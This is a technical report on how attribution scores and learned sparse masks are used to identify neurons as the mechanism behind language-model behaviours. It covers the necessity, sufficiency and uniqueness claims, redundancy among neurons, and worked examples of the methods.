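# Validating Sparse Masks and Neuron Attributions as Evidence of Mechanism in Language Models

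## What it means to claim that a set of neurons is the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the parts of the network that produce it. In research on language models, which predict the next piece of a text, a common result links a behaviour to a small set of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the about 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces most of subject-verb agreement in a smaller model, Pythia-1b, to 18 neurons and one attention head.

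Researchers often find such sets in one of two ways. They rank all the neurons by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one contributes to a chosen output, or they train a sparse mask, a list of values that determine whether each unit is kept or replaced. Gradient descent adjusts the mask until few units are kept and the model still produces the behaviour. If the two selections share many neurons, the overlap may justify calling the shared neurons "the mechanism" in some senses but not others, because people use the phrase for claims of very different strength.

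### Neurons, and what happens when one is replaced

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Every layer adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. In its simplest form the MLP computes

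*h* = φ(*W*₁*x*), then *m* = *W*₂*h*

where *x* is the incoming vector, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of learned weights, and φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry by itself. A neuron is one entry of *h*: a single number, its activation, which changes with the text. (Llama models compute *h* as a product of two terms, but its entries play the same part.) The second step is a weighted sum, so each neuron adds a fixed vector, its own column of *W*₂, scaled by its activation. This is why one can hope to read the layer neuron by neuron at all. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each of its 16 layers.

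A forward pass is a normal run of the model from the first layer to the last. To test a neuron, researchers repeat the pass on the same text but replace the neuron's activation with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt. All three count as ablation. The weights stay the same, and every later step uses the altered value. The change in the output therefore measures how the rest of the network responds to the replacement, which is not quite the same as what the neuron contributed before.

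The choice of replacement activations affects which computations an intervention disrupts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Zeroing activations there may disrupt the handling of English, of landmarks or of factual statements in general, while copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two prompts. They also warn about backup components, which contribute little in a normal run but take over when another component fails. In one study they cite, backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation understated the original component's importance.

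Studies also differ in which units they examine. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean one row of a weight matrix, which produces one output dimension. Zeroing a row of the matrix that feeds *h* silences one neuron in the sense used here, but zeroing a row of *W*₂ silences one dimension of the layer's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes. Other studies work with whole attention heads or with the connections between parts. A circuit, which is a subset of units or connections proposed to carry out a behaviour, can consist of any of these.

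Sets over different units cannot be compared directly, and neither can their sizes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits for subject-verb agreement were about a hundred times smaller when they counted entries of *h* instead of entries of *m*. They also treat the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Shilov and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of a prompt, while Yao and colleagues also score them at the subject of the sentence, so two lists of "neurons" may describe different places in the computation.

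### Six claims in one phrase

"We found the neurons for X" can mean that the set predicts X, that ablating it damages X (necessity), or that intervening on it alone produces X (sufficiency). It can also mean that the set affects only X and a comparable set of other units does not reproduce the effect (specificity), that no substantially different set passes the same tests (uniqueness), or that someone understands what the neurons do in the computation.

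An invented model with two redundant neurons shows how much these can differ. The model must produce either "is" or "are" after a subject. Neurons A and B both have activation 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and the later layers produce "are" whenever A + B is at least 1. The later layers also use A, but not B, to select between "their" and "its".

| Claim | Test | A alone | A and B together |
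|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Guess the subject's number from the activation | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary | Set to 0 after a plural subject | No, B still gives "are" | Yes, the model writes "is" |
| Sufficient | Set to 1 after a singular subject | Yes | Yes |
| Specific | Check whether anything else changes | No, "their" changes too | No, "their" changes too |
| Unique | Look for another set that passes the same tests | No, B does equally well at "are" | Yes |
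| Understood | Work out what the neurons respond to | Open | Open |

The last row is unresolved because none of the other tests distinguish grammatical number from whether the subject ends in "s". A sentence about "the children" might, because "children" is plural but doesn't end in "s".

If someone keeps A and ablates everything else that affects the choice, the model still writes "are". Faithfulness is how well the behaviour survives when everything outside the set is ablated, so A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that when either of two connections is enough, the sparsest faithful circuit needs only one of them. A mask that training pushes towards few units will tend to drop A or B, and which one it drops may depend on something as arbitrary as the mask's starting values.

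Real models show this kind of redundancy. Removing any one of the six "an" neurons barely affects the prediction, but removing several at once disrupts it, a pattern that Shilov and colleagues call "redundant voting". Eswar and colleagues used two attribution methods to choose which weight rows to zero to make models refuse harmful requests. The methods chose largely different rows, yet both edits installed refusal, while zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer did not. They therefore claim sufficiency and specificity, but explicitly disclaim necessity and uniqueness.

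Prediction is the weakest of the six. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical language models, the top-ranked neurons detected hallucinations better than random ones mainly when the detector used fewer than about 50 neurons. With 300, the two groups performed about equally because many neurons carry overlapping information. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers evidence of specificity. It reports single neurons in Qwen2.5 tied to one person or thing. Driving such a neuron negative makes the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but leaves control entities near their baseline. The agreement circuit of Yao and colleagues is partial evidence of an understood role, since they trace the subject's grammatical number from neurons at the subject, through one attention head, to the neurons that affect the verb.

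Even the word "sufficient" means different things in different papers. Shilov and colleagues call a set sufficient if it preserves the prediction when they zero nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, which is faithfulness within those layers. Yao and colleagues use the word for a set whose activations, copied from a sentence with the opposite number, flip the verb's number. For Eswar and colleagues, a set is sufficient if zeroing it makes the behaviour appear.

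Papers often make stronger claims than their tests support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, coded 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings, and their coding depends on judgement calls about verbs such as "encodes". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten deliberately chosen papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its causal claim would hold. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a high test score shows the proposed mechanism is consistent with the model, but other mechanisms may be too.

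### From overlap to mechanism

The rest of this report examines the inference that if an attribution method ranks certain neurons highly for behaviour X, and a mask trained to preserve X keeps many of them, then those neurons are the mechanism of X.

Agreement between a learned mask and an attribution method is persuasive only if the two are independent, at least in the sense that they tend to go wrong in different ways. Their independence is doubtful because both usually follow gradients of a similar objective on the same prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) prove in *Matryoshka attribution* that, for their own mask-learning method, the expected scores after a single training step equal a form of integrated gradients, a standard attribution method. Further training can move the mask away from that starting point, and one has to measure how far in each case.

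The inference also needs a fair baseline for how much a ranking and a mask would overlap by chance. Two random draws from hundreds of thousands of neurons would share almost none, so nearly any overlap looks impressive by comparison. But neither method selects neurons at random. Shilov and colleagues had to set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which they define as neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, regardless of topic. If a ranking and a mask both include neurons like these, they will overlap without having found anything specific to X.

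Agreement between two selections does not establish that the shared neurons affect the behaviour, so ablation has to show this. Calling those neurons "the mechanism" further assumes that the neurons outside the overlap are dispensable. This assumption fails in the invented model. If the mask keeps A and drops B, its overlap with any ranking excludes B, even though B has the same function as A. If the ranking selects only B, the overlap is empty, even though both methods have found a neuron that matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) summarises these distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

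Overlap still has some value as evidence. Shilov and colleagues checked their attribution score against 28 neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) had identified for addition in the same model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* learned which subspaces mattered causally, then picked neurons whose output weights aligned with them. The top 40 neurons by attribution recovered between 61% and 93% of that list. This comparison is better than most because the reference list came from a rather different procedure, and Shilov and colleagues still went on to ablate the groups they found. Yao and colleagues call their attribution method a "hypothesis generator", which seems right.

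### The knowledge-neuron episode

Researchers have already argued at length over what a located set of neurons shows. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron by integrated gradients, raising its activation in steps from zero to its actual value and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored high on most of its differently worded prompts. This was meant to filter out neurons for syntax or particular words and keep those for the fact.

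This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, out of 36,864. Two facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by raw activation. Doubling the fact's neurons raised the probability by 31%. Rewriting the output weights of about four neurons replaced the old fact with a new one in 34% of attempts, while the same edit to random neurons never did. Dai and colleagues interpreted the neurons as expressing the fact and hypothesized that the MLP layers store it.

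The small size of the neuron sets deserves less weight than it tends to get, because it was partly a result of tuning. Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold until the sets averaged between two and five neurons. The cruder activation baseline, tuned in the same way, averaged 3.96.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a determiner fits its noun, as in "those horses" and "that horses", and found two neurons in BERT's upper layers. One appeared for every pair with "these" or "those", and the other for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% with "that". Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural modifiers in general, including words such as "several" that were not used in the search. By Niu and colleagues' measures, grammar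 was about as localised as facts, and in the same layers.

It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to occur near plural nouns. Yet suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and the wrong form. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" that do not amount to knowledge, and that an account of factual recall has to include attention and the way layers build on each other.

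The search was supposed to screen out syntax, but it returned a clear result on a purely syntactic task, so a clear result cannot by itself show that the neurons hold a fact. Niu and colleagues do not dispute that the neurons Dai and colleagues found affected the answers. One could also argue that finding grammatical number in the same layers as facts is unsurprising, since a model has to store it somewhere. The low rate of overturned choices is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the neurons are irrelevant or that backup neurons compensate for them. Either way, it counts against calling two neurons the mechanism.

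Later work has mostly questioned the idea that each fact has one fixed set of neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) introduced "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes as subsets that can each express the same fact independently. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) found facts with no stable set across rewordings of the question, and proposed that the neurons depend on the query and that attention helps select them. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the attribution on 20 prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons each ranked near the top for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, regardless of the fact, and zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The replication was small and covered one layer of a different kind of model, and Balogh leaves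 open whether BERT behaves the same way.

The method is still in use. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find "know-bias neurons" and amplifies them to reduce social bias in a model's answers.

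## Ranking neurons by attribution

An attribution method needs one number, *f*, that summarises the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, *f* is usually the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model computes for possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", *f* could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Most methods also use a comparison prompt, such as "The key to the cabinet". If a neuron's activation is *v* on the original prompt and *v*′ on the comparison prompt, its score estimates how far *f* would fall if its activation on the original prompt changed from *v* to *v*′.

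### From single replacements to relevance patching

The direct way to find out is to ablate the neuron, with *v*′ as the replacement, and take

effect = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*v*′)

Each neuron requires its own forward pass, in addition to the two that record the activations, and all of these passes must be repeated for every prompt pair. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron at each token position separately, which gives 2.7 billion cases for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

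Ablating units in groups first can reduce the computation needed. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, discard groups that have little effect and split the rest. In checks against exhaustive ablation, they recovered 97.0% of the units with the largest effects using 2.14% of the computation. Their units are entries of the MLP's output, so the saving may not carry over to neurons.

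Most researchers use gradients instead. A backward pass computes, for every neuron at once, the rate at which *f* changes when that neuron's activation changes slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the difference in activation:

score = (*v* − *v*′) × ∂*f*/∂*v*

Scoring every neuron in the model takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks MLP neurons this way and explains that a neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that activation.

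The formula treats *f* as a straight line between *v* and *v*′, so it fails badly when *f* levels off. Suppose a neuron has *f* = min(*v*, 1), which rises with the activation up to 1 and stays flat after that. Its activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt. Replacing 3 with 0 lowers *f* from 1 to 0, a true effect of 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the neuron's score is zero and it ranks at the bottom.

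Integrated gradients, the method behind the knowledge-neuron scores, avoids this by averaging the gradient over *S* steps from *v*′ to *v*:

score = (*v* − *v*′) × (1/*S*) Σᵢ ∂*f*/∂*v*, with the gradient taken at *v*′ + (*i*/*S*)(*v* − *v*′) for *i* = 1, …, *S*

With ten steps, the invented neuron has gradient 1 at activations 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and gradient 0 at the other seven points. The score is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and more steps bring it closer to 1.

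The number of passes needed depends on whether the neurons' activations change separately or together. If one neuron's activation changes while the others keep their original values, *S* backward passes score only that neuron. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that scoring attention heads one at a time like this would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters. If many neurons change together, the same *S* passes score all of them, but each gradient also reflects changes in the other neurons. A third option is to blend the input vectors of the two prompts and compute the activations from the result. Arora and colleagues, in their study of the neuron basis, list three versions of integrated gradients for internal units and note that these need not satisfy the axioms that motivated the original method.

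Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changes the backward pass itself. It starts from *f* and divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back through the network. The rules for dividing aim to keep the total constant. A neuron's share is its activation times a coefficient ρ that collects everything passed back to it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this coefficient in place of the gradient, which gives relevance patching, or RelP:

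score = (*v* − *v*′) × ρ

RelP is an ordinary backward pass that treats parts of the network as constants. GELU, for example, multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. RelP holds that factor at its forward-pass value, so the multiplier is the average slope between zero and *x*, whereas a gradient would use the slope at *x*. RelP also holds the divisor in normalisation layers constant. Some versions do the same with the attention weights, so a neuron's attribution excludes any effect it has by changing which tokens a head attends to.

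Models such as Llama need one more rule, because their MLPs multiply two terms that both depend on the input. If the terms are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but input times gradient assigns 3 × 4 to one term and 4 × 3 to the other, a total of 24. The "half rule" divides the gradient by two at each such product. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then add up correctly, and that without the rule the credit for every path through such an MLP would double.

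For the invented neuron, the same treatment holds *f*/*v* constant at 1/3. The table compares the methods on this neuron, first with a comparison activation of 0 and then with 1.

| Score | Passes for *N* neurons, one prompt pair | *v*′ = 0 | *v*′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replacement | *N* + 2 forward | 1 | 0 |
| Difference × gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | About 10 forward and backward if neurons move together, 10*N* if they move alone | 0.9 | 0 |
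| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1 | 0.67 |

RelP is right in the first case and wrong in the second, because its multiplier describes the path from zero and *f* is flat between 1 and 3. The plain gradient is wrong in the first case and right in the second.

On real models, RelP usually comes closer than attribution patching to the results of actual replacement. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both methods on a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives an object. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual replacement was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. In Qwen2-7B, one of the larger models they tried, the correlations were 0.471 and 0.622. For attention outputs the gap was often small, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching did slightly better. None of these figures is for single neurons.

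Zhang and Wang traced most of the gradient's error to the nonlinear response of the layers after the component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error on the five most important attention heads was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on factual recall. In GPT-2, the gradient ranked one head 27th in importance when its true rank was seventh. Their correction, which adds a term for the curvature of *f*, moved that head up to 12th, but it reduced the error by only 2–7% for neurons measured after the nonlinearity, the kind discussed here. It would also fail on the invented neuron, because both the slope and the curvature are zero at an activation of 3. They also propose splitting the correction into several steps, which would help.

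Kramár and colleagues describe another way for an important neuron to get a score near zero. Suppose a neuron raises *f* by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores.

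Mean activation and weight magnitude are worth computing as baseline rankings, and both take much less compute. Mean activation takes one forward pass per prompt, and weight magnitude, the length of the neuron's column in the output matrix, takes none. Neither depends on *f*, so either can rank first a neuron whose output has no effect on the behaviour. Weight magnitude also gives the same ranking for every behaviour. If a learned mask agrees with these baselines about as well as with a gradient ranking, the agreement is little evidence about the behaviour. These baselines are not always competitive, as the raw-activation baseline for knowledge neurons showed.

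### Neurons that back each other up

Even the exact effect of replacing one neuron can mislead. In the invented model with the redundant neurons A and B, let *f* = min(A + B, 1). After a plural subject, both activations are 1. Setting either to 0 leaves *f* at 1, so both neurons score zero even though they are jointly necessary. The plain gradient is also zero, because *f* is flat at A + B = 2. Integrated gradients gives zero too if only one neuron is varied at a time.

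If both neurons move from 0 to 1 together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each neuron 0.5. RelP gives the same scores because it holds the ratio *f*/(A + B) constant at 1/2. These scores are more useful than two zeros, but they don't match the effect of removing one neuron, which is zero. A researcher who checked the ranking by ablating one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that A and B were false positives. The same problem affects the accuracy figures above, because both Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Zhang and Wang measure accuracy against the effect of replacing one component at a time.

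Strong neurons can also hide weak ones. Sovrano and colleagues found groups in which ablating one unit changed most of the answers that ablating the whole group changed, so the other units seemed to add little. Their group search relies on this pattern to find dominant units quickly, but it would not solve the problem of A and B. The search would keep the pair because of its large effect, then split it and find that neither member has an effect alone.

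Knowing how neurons combine would require ablating every subset of them, and *n* neurons have 2*ⁿ* subsets. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora et al.) gives the same count for a complete causal account of *n* components. For the 131,072 neurons of Pythia-1b, the number of subsets has more than 39,000 digits. Every practical ranking therefore leaves out most interactions, and the methods differ in which ones they omit.

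### What a score cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that completeness, an apparently reassuring property of integrated gradients, can be a liability. A method is complete if its scores for an input *x* sum to *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f* over the baseline. The paper's theorem covers any complete method that is also linear, meaning that when *f* is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, are both complete and linear.

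The theorem has two further conditions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Under these conditions, using the score to distinguish two local behaviours, such as *f* rising or falling as the feature increases, is no better in the worst case than tossing a coin, because the probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour sum to at most 1.

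For the invented neuron, with an activation of 3 and a baseline of 0, exact integrated gradients gives a score of 1 whether *f* = min(*v*, 1) or *f* = *v*/3. The scores are the same even though a small change in the activation changes *f* only in the second case. The plain gradient distinguishes the two cases because it is 0 in the first and 1/3 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always makes this distinction correctly when the change is small enough.

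The theorem is about a model's input features, but one can treat the layers after a neuron as the function *f* and the neuron's activation as the feature. A high score would then not prove that *f* responds to small changes in that neuron. This would not show that integrated gradients orders the neurons of a particular trained model at random, because the theorem covers the worst case over many possible models. The theorem also does not cover the effect of moving a neuron all the way to its baseline. When only one neuron varies, completeness makes its integrated gradients score exactly equal to that effect. With many neurons, completeness guarantees only the sum of their scores, and different rankings can have the same sum.

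Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, where the worst case need not occur. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing both at deciding whether raising a feature raises the output and at deciding whether the output depends on the feature at all. Simpler local methods could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. They advise defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly, which for neurons means intervening on them.

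This puts completeness in an odd position. Arora and colleagues present it as an advantage of RelP, since no credit appears or disappears on the way back, whereas here it is half of what makes a score uninformative. Whether the theorem covers RelP is less clear, because RelP's scores depend on how one writes the network as well as on the function it computes. (*Matryoshka attribution* claims an exemption for its learned ordering, which optimises a chosen loss directly.)

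### Choices that change the ranking

Two researchers can use the same method on the same model and still get different lists of neurons. One reason is that they may choose different outputs *f*. A neuron that raises the logits of both "are" and "is" by 2 gets a score of 2 if *f* is the logit of "are" alone, and 0 if *f* is the difference between the two logits. Using the difference therefore removes neurons that promote verbs in general, while a broader output keeps more of them.

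The comparison prompt has a similar role. With "The key to the cabinet" as the comparison, a neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, whereas a baseline of zero credits it for its whole activation. Yao and colleagues tried both on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. The two rankings had the same top 50 neurons in the same order and shared 944 of their top 1,024. The difference was small, apparently because *f* was already specific to grammatical number, and it could be larger for a less specific output.

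Another of their comparisons made a bigger difference. They normally block the gradient through other MLPs, so that a neuron gets credit only for its direct effect on *f* and for effects that travel through attention. Counting the total effect instead kept 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. Direct scores undervalue neurons that work through later MLPs, while total scores can credit both a neuron and the later neurons that relay its effect. Integrated gradients and RelP shared 44 of the top 50. All 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 under every one of these scores, so the choice of score mainly affected lower-ranked neurons.

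One also has to decide how to treat negative scores. Yao and colleagues rank from the most positive down, which selects neurons that support the correct verb. Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value, which also selects neurons that work against it. The two rankings are suited to different questions, and there is little reason to expect a mask trained to preserve the behaviour to keep the opposing neurons.

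The sign matters even more when scores are averaged over prompts. If *f* is the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect one's, a neuron that always pushes towards "are" might score +4 on plural subjects and −4 on singular ones. In a balanced dataset, its average score is 0, but its average absolute score is 4. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging so that real effects do not cancel. But for agreement, the cancellation is useful, because a neuron that pushes towards "are" regardless of the subject does not track the subject's number.

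The relevant neuron may be at a token before the last one. *ADAG* (2026) measured each neuron's contribution to the correct next token in 100 web documents. In the first layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier position more than half of the time. Arora and colleagues also found relevant neurons at earlier tokens in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons in the middle layers responded to the number of the subject at "secretaries" and "near", while neurons in the last layers related to the form of the coming verb at "cars". A ranking restricted to the last token would find only the neurons in the last layers.

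### How small a neuron circuit can be

Many researchers have doubted that neurons are the right units to rank, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. Arora and colleagues tested whether these features give smaller circuits than neurons do.

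They used four kinds of agreement sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", with 300 pairs of prompts for finding each circuit and 40 for evaluating it. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. For each type of unit, they ranked all the units by attribution and measured the faithfulness of the top *k* while replacing the activations of the rest with their averages. They also ablated the top *k* units to see how much of the logit difference remained. Plotting both results against *k* shows how large a circuit has to be.

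With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were already a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP-output entries, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP closed that gap, using one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. About 100 neurons were enough to control agreement, and at about 200 both curves were nearly perfect. Neuron circuits were also smaller than MLP-output circuits when the researchers searched for circuits without comparison prompts. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were again much smaller than MLP-output circuits and competitive with sparse autoencoder circuits.

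Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better than MLP outputs because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons. The entries of the output have no similar reason to align with meaningful quantities. Consistent with this explanation, neuron scores were more spread out than output scores and had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for much of the effect.

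This seems to contradict Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of agreement in Pythia-70M, while about 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of it. The discrepancy probably comes from the choice of unit. They followed an earlier study's procedure, and according to Arora and colleagues, earlier work used MLP outputs as "neurons". The models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison does not isolate one cause.

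The ablation covered only MLP neurons, so attention still carried information between positions, and the result doesn't show that 100 neurons handle agreement on their own. RelP's advantage also seems to depend on the size of the units. On a benchmark that ranks connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, its average error in Llama-3.1 was 0.08, the same as the plain gradient method's.

Arora and colleagues also studied a task with several steps, using the chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. They defined *f* as the sum of the five highest logits, a much less specific output than the agreement difference. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many token positions.

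On the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this could change the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

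The researchers tested one layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group more broadly, on 50 questions. Changing its activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is better evidence than the group results, because the same neuron had the same effect on questions about different places. For the Dallas groups, the researchers chose both the members and the strength of the intervention, which makes a favourable result easier to get. They also set aside 234 other high-scoring neurons, whose part in the answer remains unexplained.

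Automatic descriptions are a weak basis for such choices. In the agreement circuit, one of the highest-scoring neurons at the subject had a label about the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). The researchers found plural English subjects in the texts that drove it most strongly in the negative direction.

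## Selecting neurons with a learned sparse mask

A ranking scores every neuron, but the researcher still has to decide how many of the top neurons to keep, and the scores miss most interactions between neurons. Training a mask searches for a set directly by adjusting all the keep-or-replace choices together, so whether one neuron stays depends on which others stay.

### The objective, and one step of training

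The model's weights stay frozen. Each neuron gets one trainable number, which determines a mask value *m* between 0 and 1. If the neuron's activation is *h* and its replacement is *r*, the later layers receive

*mh* + (1 − *m*)*r*

A value of 1 keeps the neuron, 0 ablates it, and anything in between blends the two. To preserve a behaviour, gradient descent minimises

task loss + λ × (sum of the mask values)

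The task loss is small when the model still produces the behaviour. On its own, it would allow the mask to keep every neuron, so the second term adds a penalty of λ for each neuron kept. After training, the researcher rounds every mask value to 0 or 1, usually with a threshold of 0.5, and selects the neurons with a value of 1.

Suppose a model has two neurons, C and D, each with activation 1 and replacement 0. C adds 3 to the output *f* and D adds 1, so the intact model has *f* = 4. With mask values *c* and *d*, the output is *f* = 3*c* + *d*. Let the task loss be (4 − *f*)² and λ be 5. Each neuron's mask value is σ(*s*), where *s* is that neuron's trainable number and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both trainable numbers start at 0, so *c* = *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 2.

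| One gradient step | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the task loss for the mask value | −2 × (4 − 2) × 3 = −12 | −2 × (4 − 2) × 1 = −4 |
| After adding λ | −7 | +1 |
| Times the sigmoid's slope at 0, which is 0.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| New *s*, with a step size of 1 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| New mask value | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The output is now 2.99, so the shortfall has halved. This halves the task gradient for D, from −4 to about −2, but the penalty is still 5, so D's mask value will fall faster on the next step. D has become less useful because the mask now keeps most of C, and a single attribution score cannot reflect that kind of change.

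Keeping C alone gives a total loss of 1 + 5 = 6, compared with 10 for keeping both and 16 for keeping neither. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 1 for keeping both and 1.5 for keeping C alone, so the same procedure would favour keeping both. The size of a learned set therefore depends on λ as well as the model, much as the size of the knowledge-neuron sets depended on a tuned threshold.

### Three ways to train a yes-or-no choice

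Gradient descent cannot train a strictly binary mask directly, because a small change in *s* usually doesn't change which neurons are selected. Most researchers get around this in one of three ways.

The simplest learned mask is a sigmoid with a temperature τ, *m* = σ(*s*/τ), where τ falls during training. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora et al.) uses this mask as a baseline and lowers τ from 50 to 0.1. A neuron with *s* = 1 has a mask value of 0.505 at τ = 50 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. Every neuron is about half present early in training, and the mask is almost binary by the end. The usual penalty is the L1 penalty from the example, which adds up the mask values. This penalty is the same for two neurons at 0.5 as for one at 1, so the falling temperature has to push the mask values toward 0 or 1.

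The hard concrete distribution makes the mask random during training. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use it to mask the connections between a model's components. For each connection they draw a number *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

σ(⅔ log(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + *a*)

where *a* is trainable. They stretch the result so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Exact zeros and ones now have a real chance of occurring. With *a* = 0, the mask value is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws, and with *a* = −3 in about 71%.

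This allows an L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero mask values regardless of size. The count has no useful gradient, but its expected value does. A unit with *a* = −3 adds 0.29 to the expected count. Bhaskar and colleagues also avoid choosing λ by hand. They set a target for the share of connections to remove, and training raises the penalty while the mask removes less than that. Runs usually end slightly below the target, so they recommend setting it above 100%.

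The third method, the straight-through estimator, rounds the mask in every forward pass but ignores the rounding in the backward pass. The loss is therefore always computed on a real ablation, but the gradient belongs to a slightly different function. Arora and colleagues tried a crude version, which passes the gradient straight to the trainable numbers, on 12 combinations of model and task. On two of them, it did only about as well as a random ordering.

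With the first two methods, rounding the mask at the end can change the result. If ten neurons each have a mask value of 0.4, the model keeps 40% of each neuron's contribution during training but loses all of it after rounding. A faithfulness score should therefore come from the rounded mask.

### Preserving a behaviour and destroying it

A mask can instead ablate a few neurons and leave the rest intact. The loss is then low when the behaviour disappears, and the penalty counts the ablated neurons. This tests necessity, whereas a mask that preserves a few neurons and ablates the rest tests faithfulness. The two kinds of mask can select different neurons from the same model.

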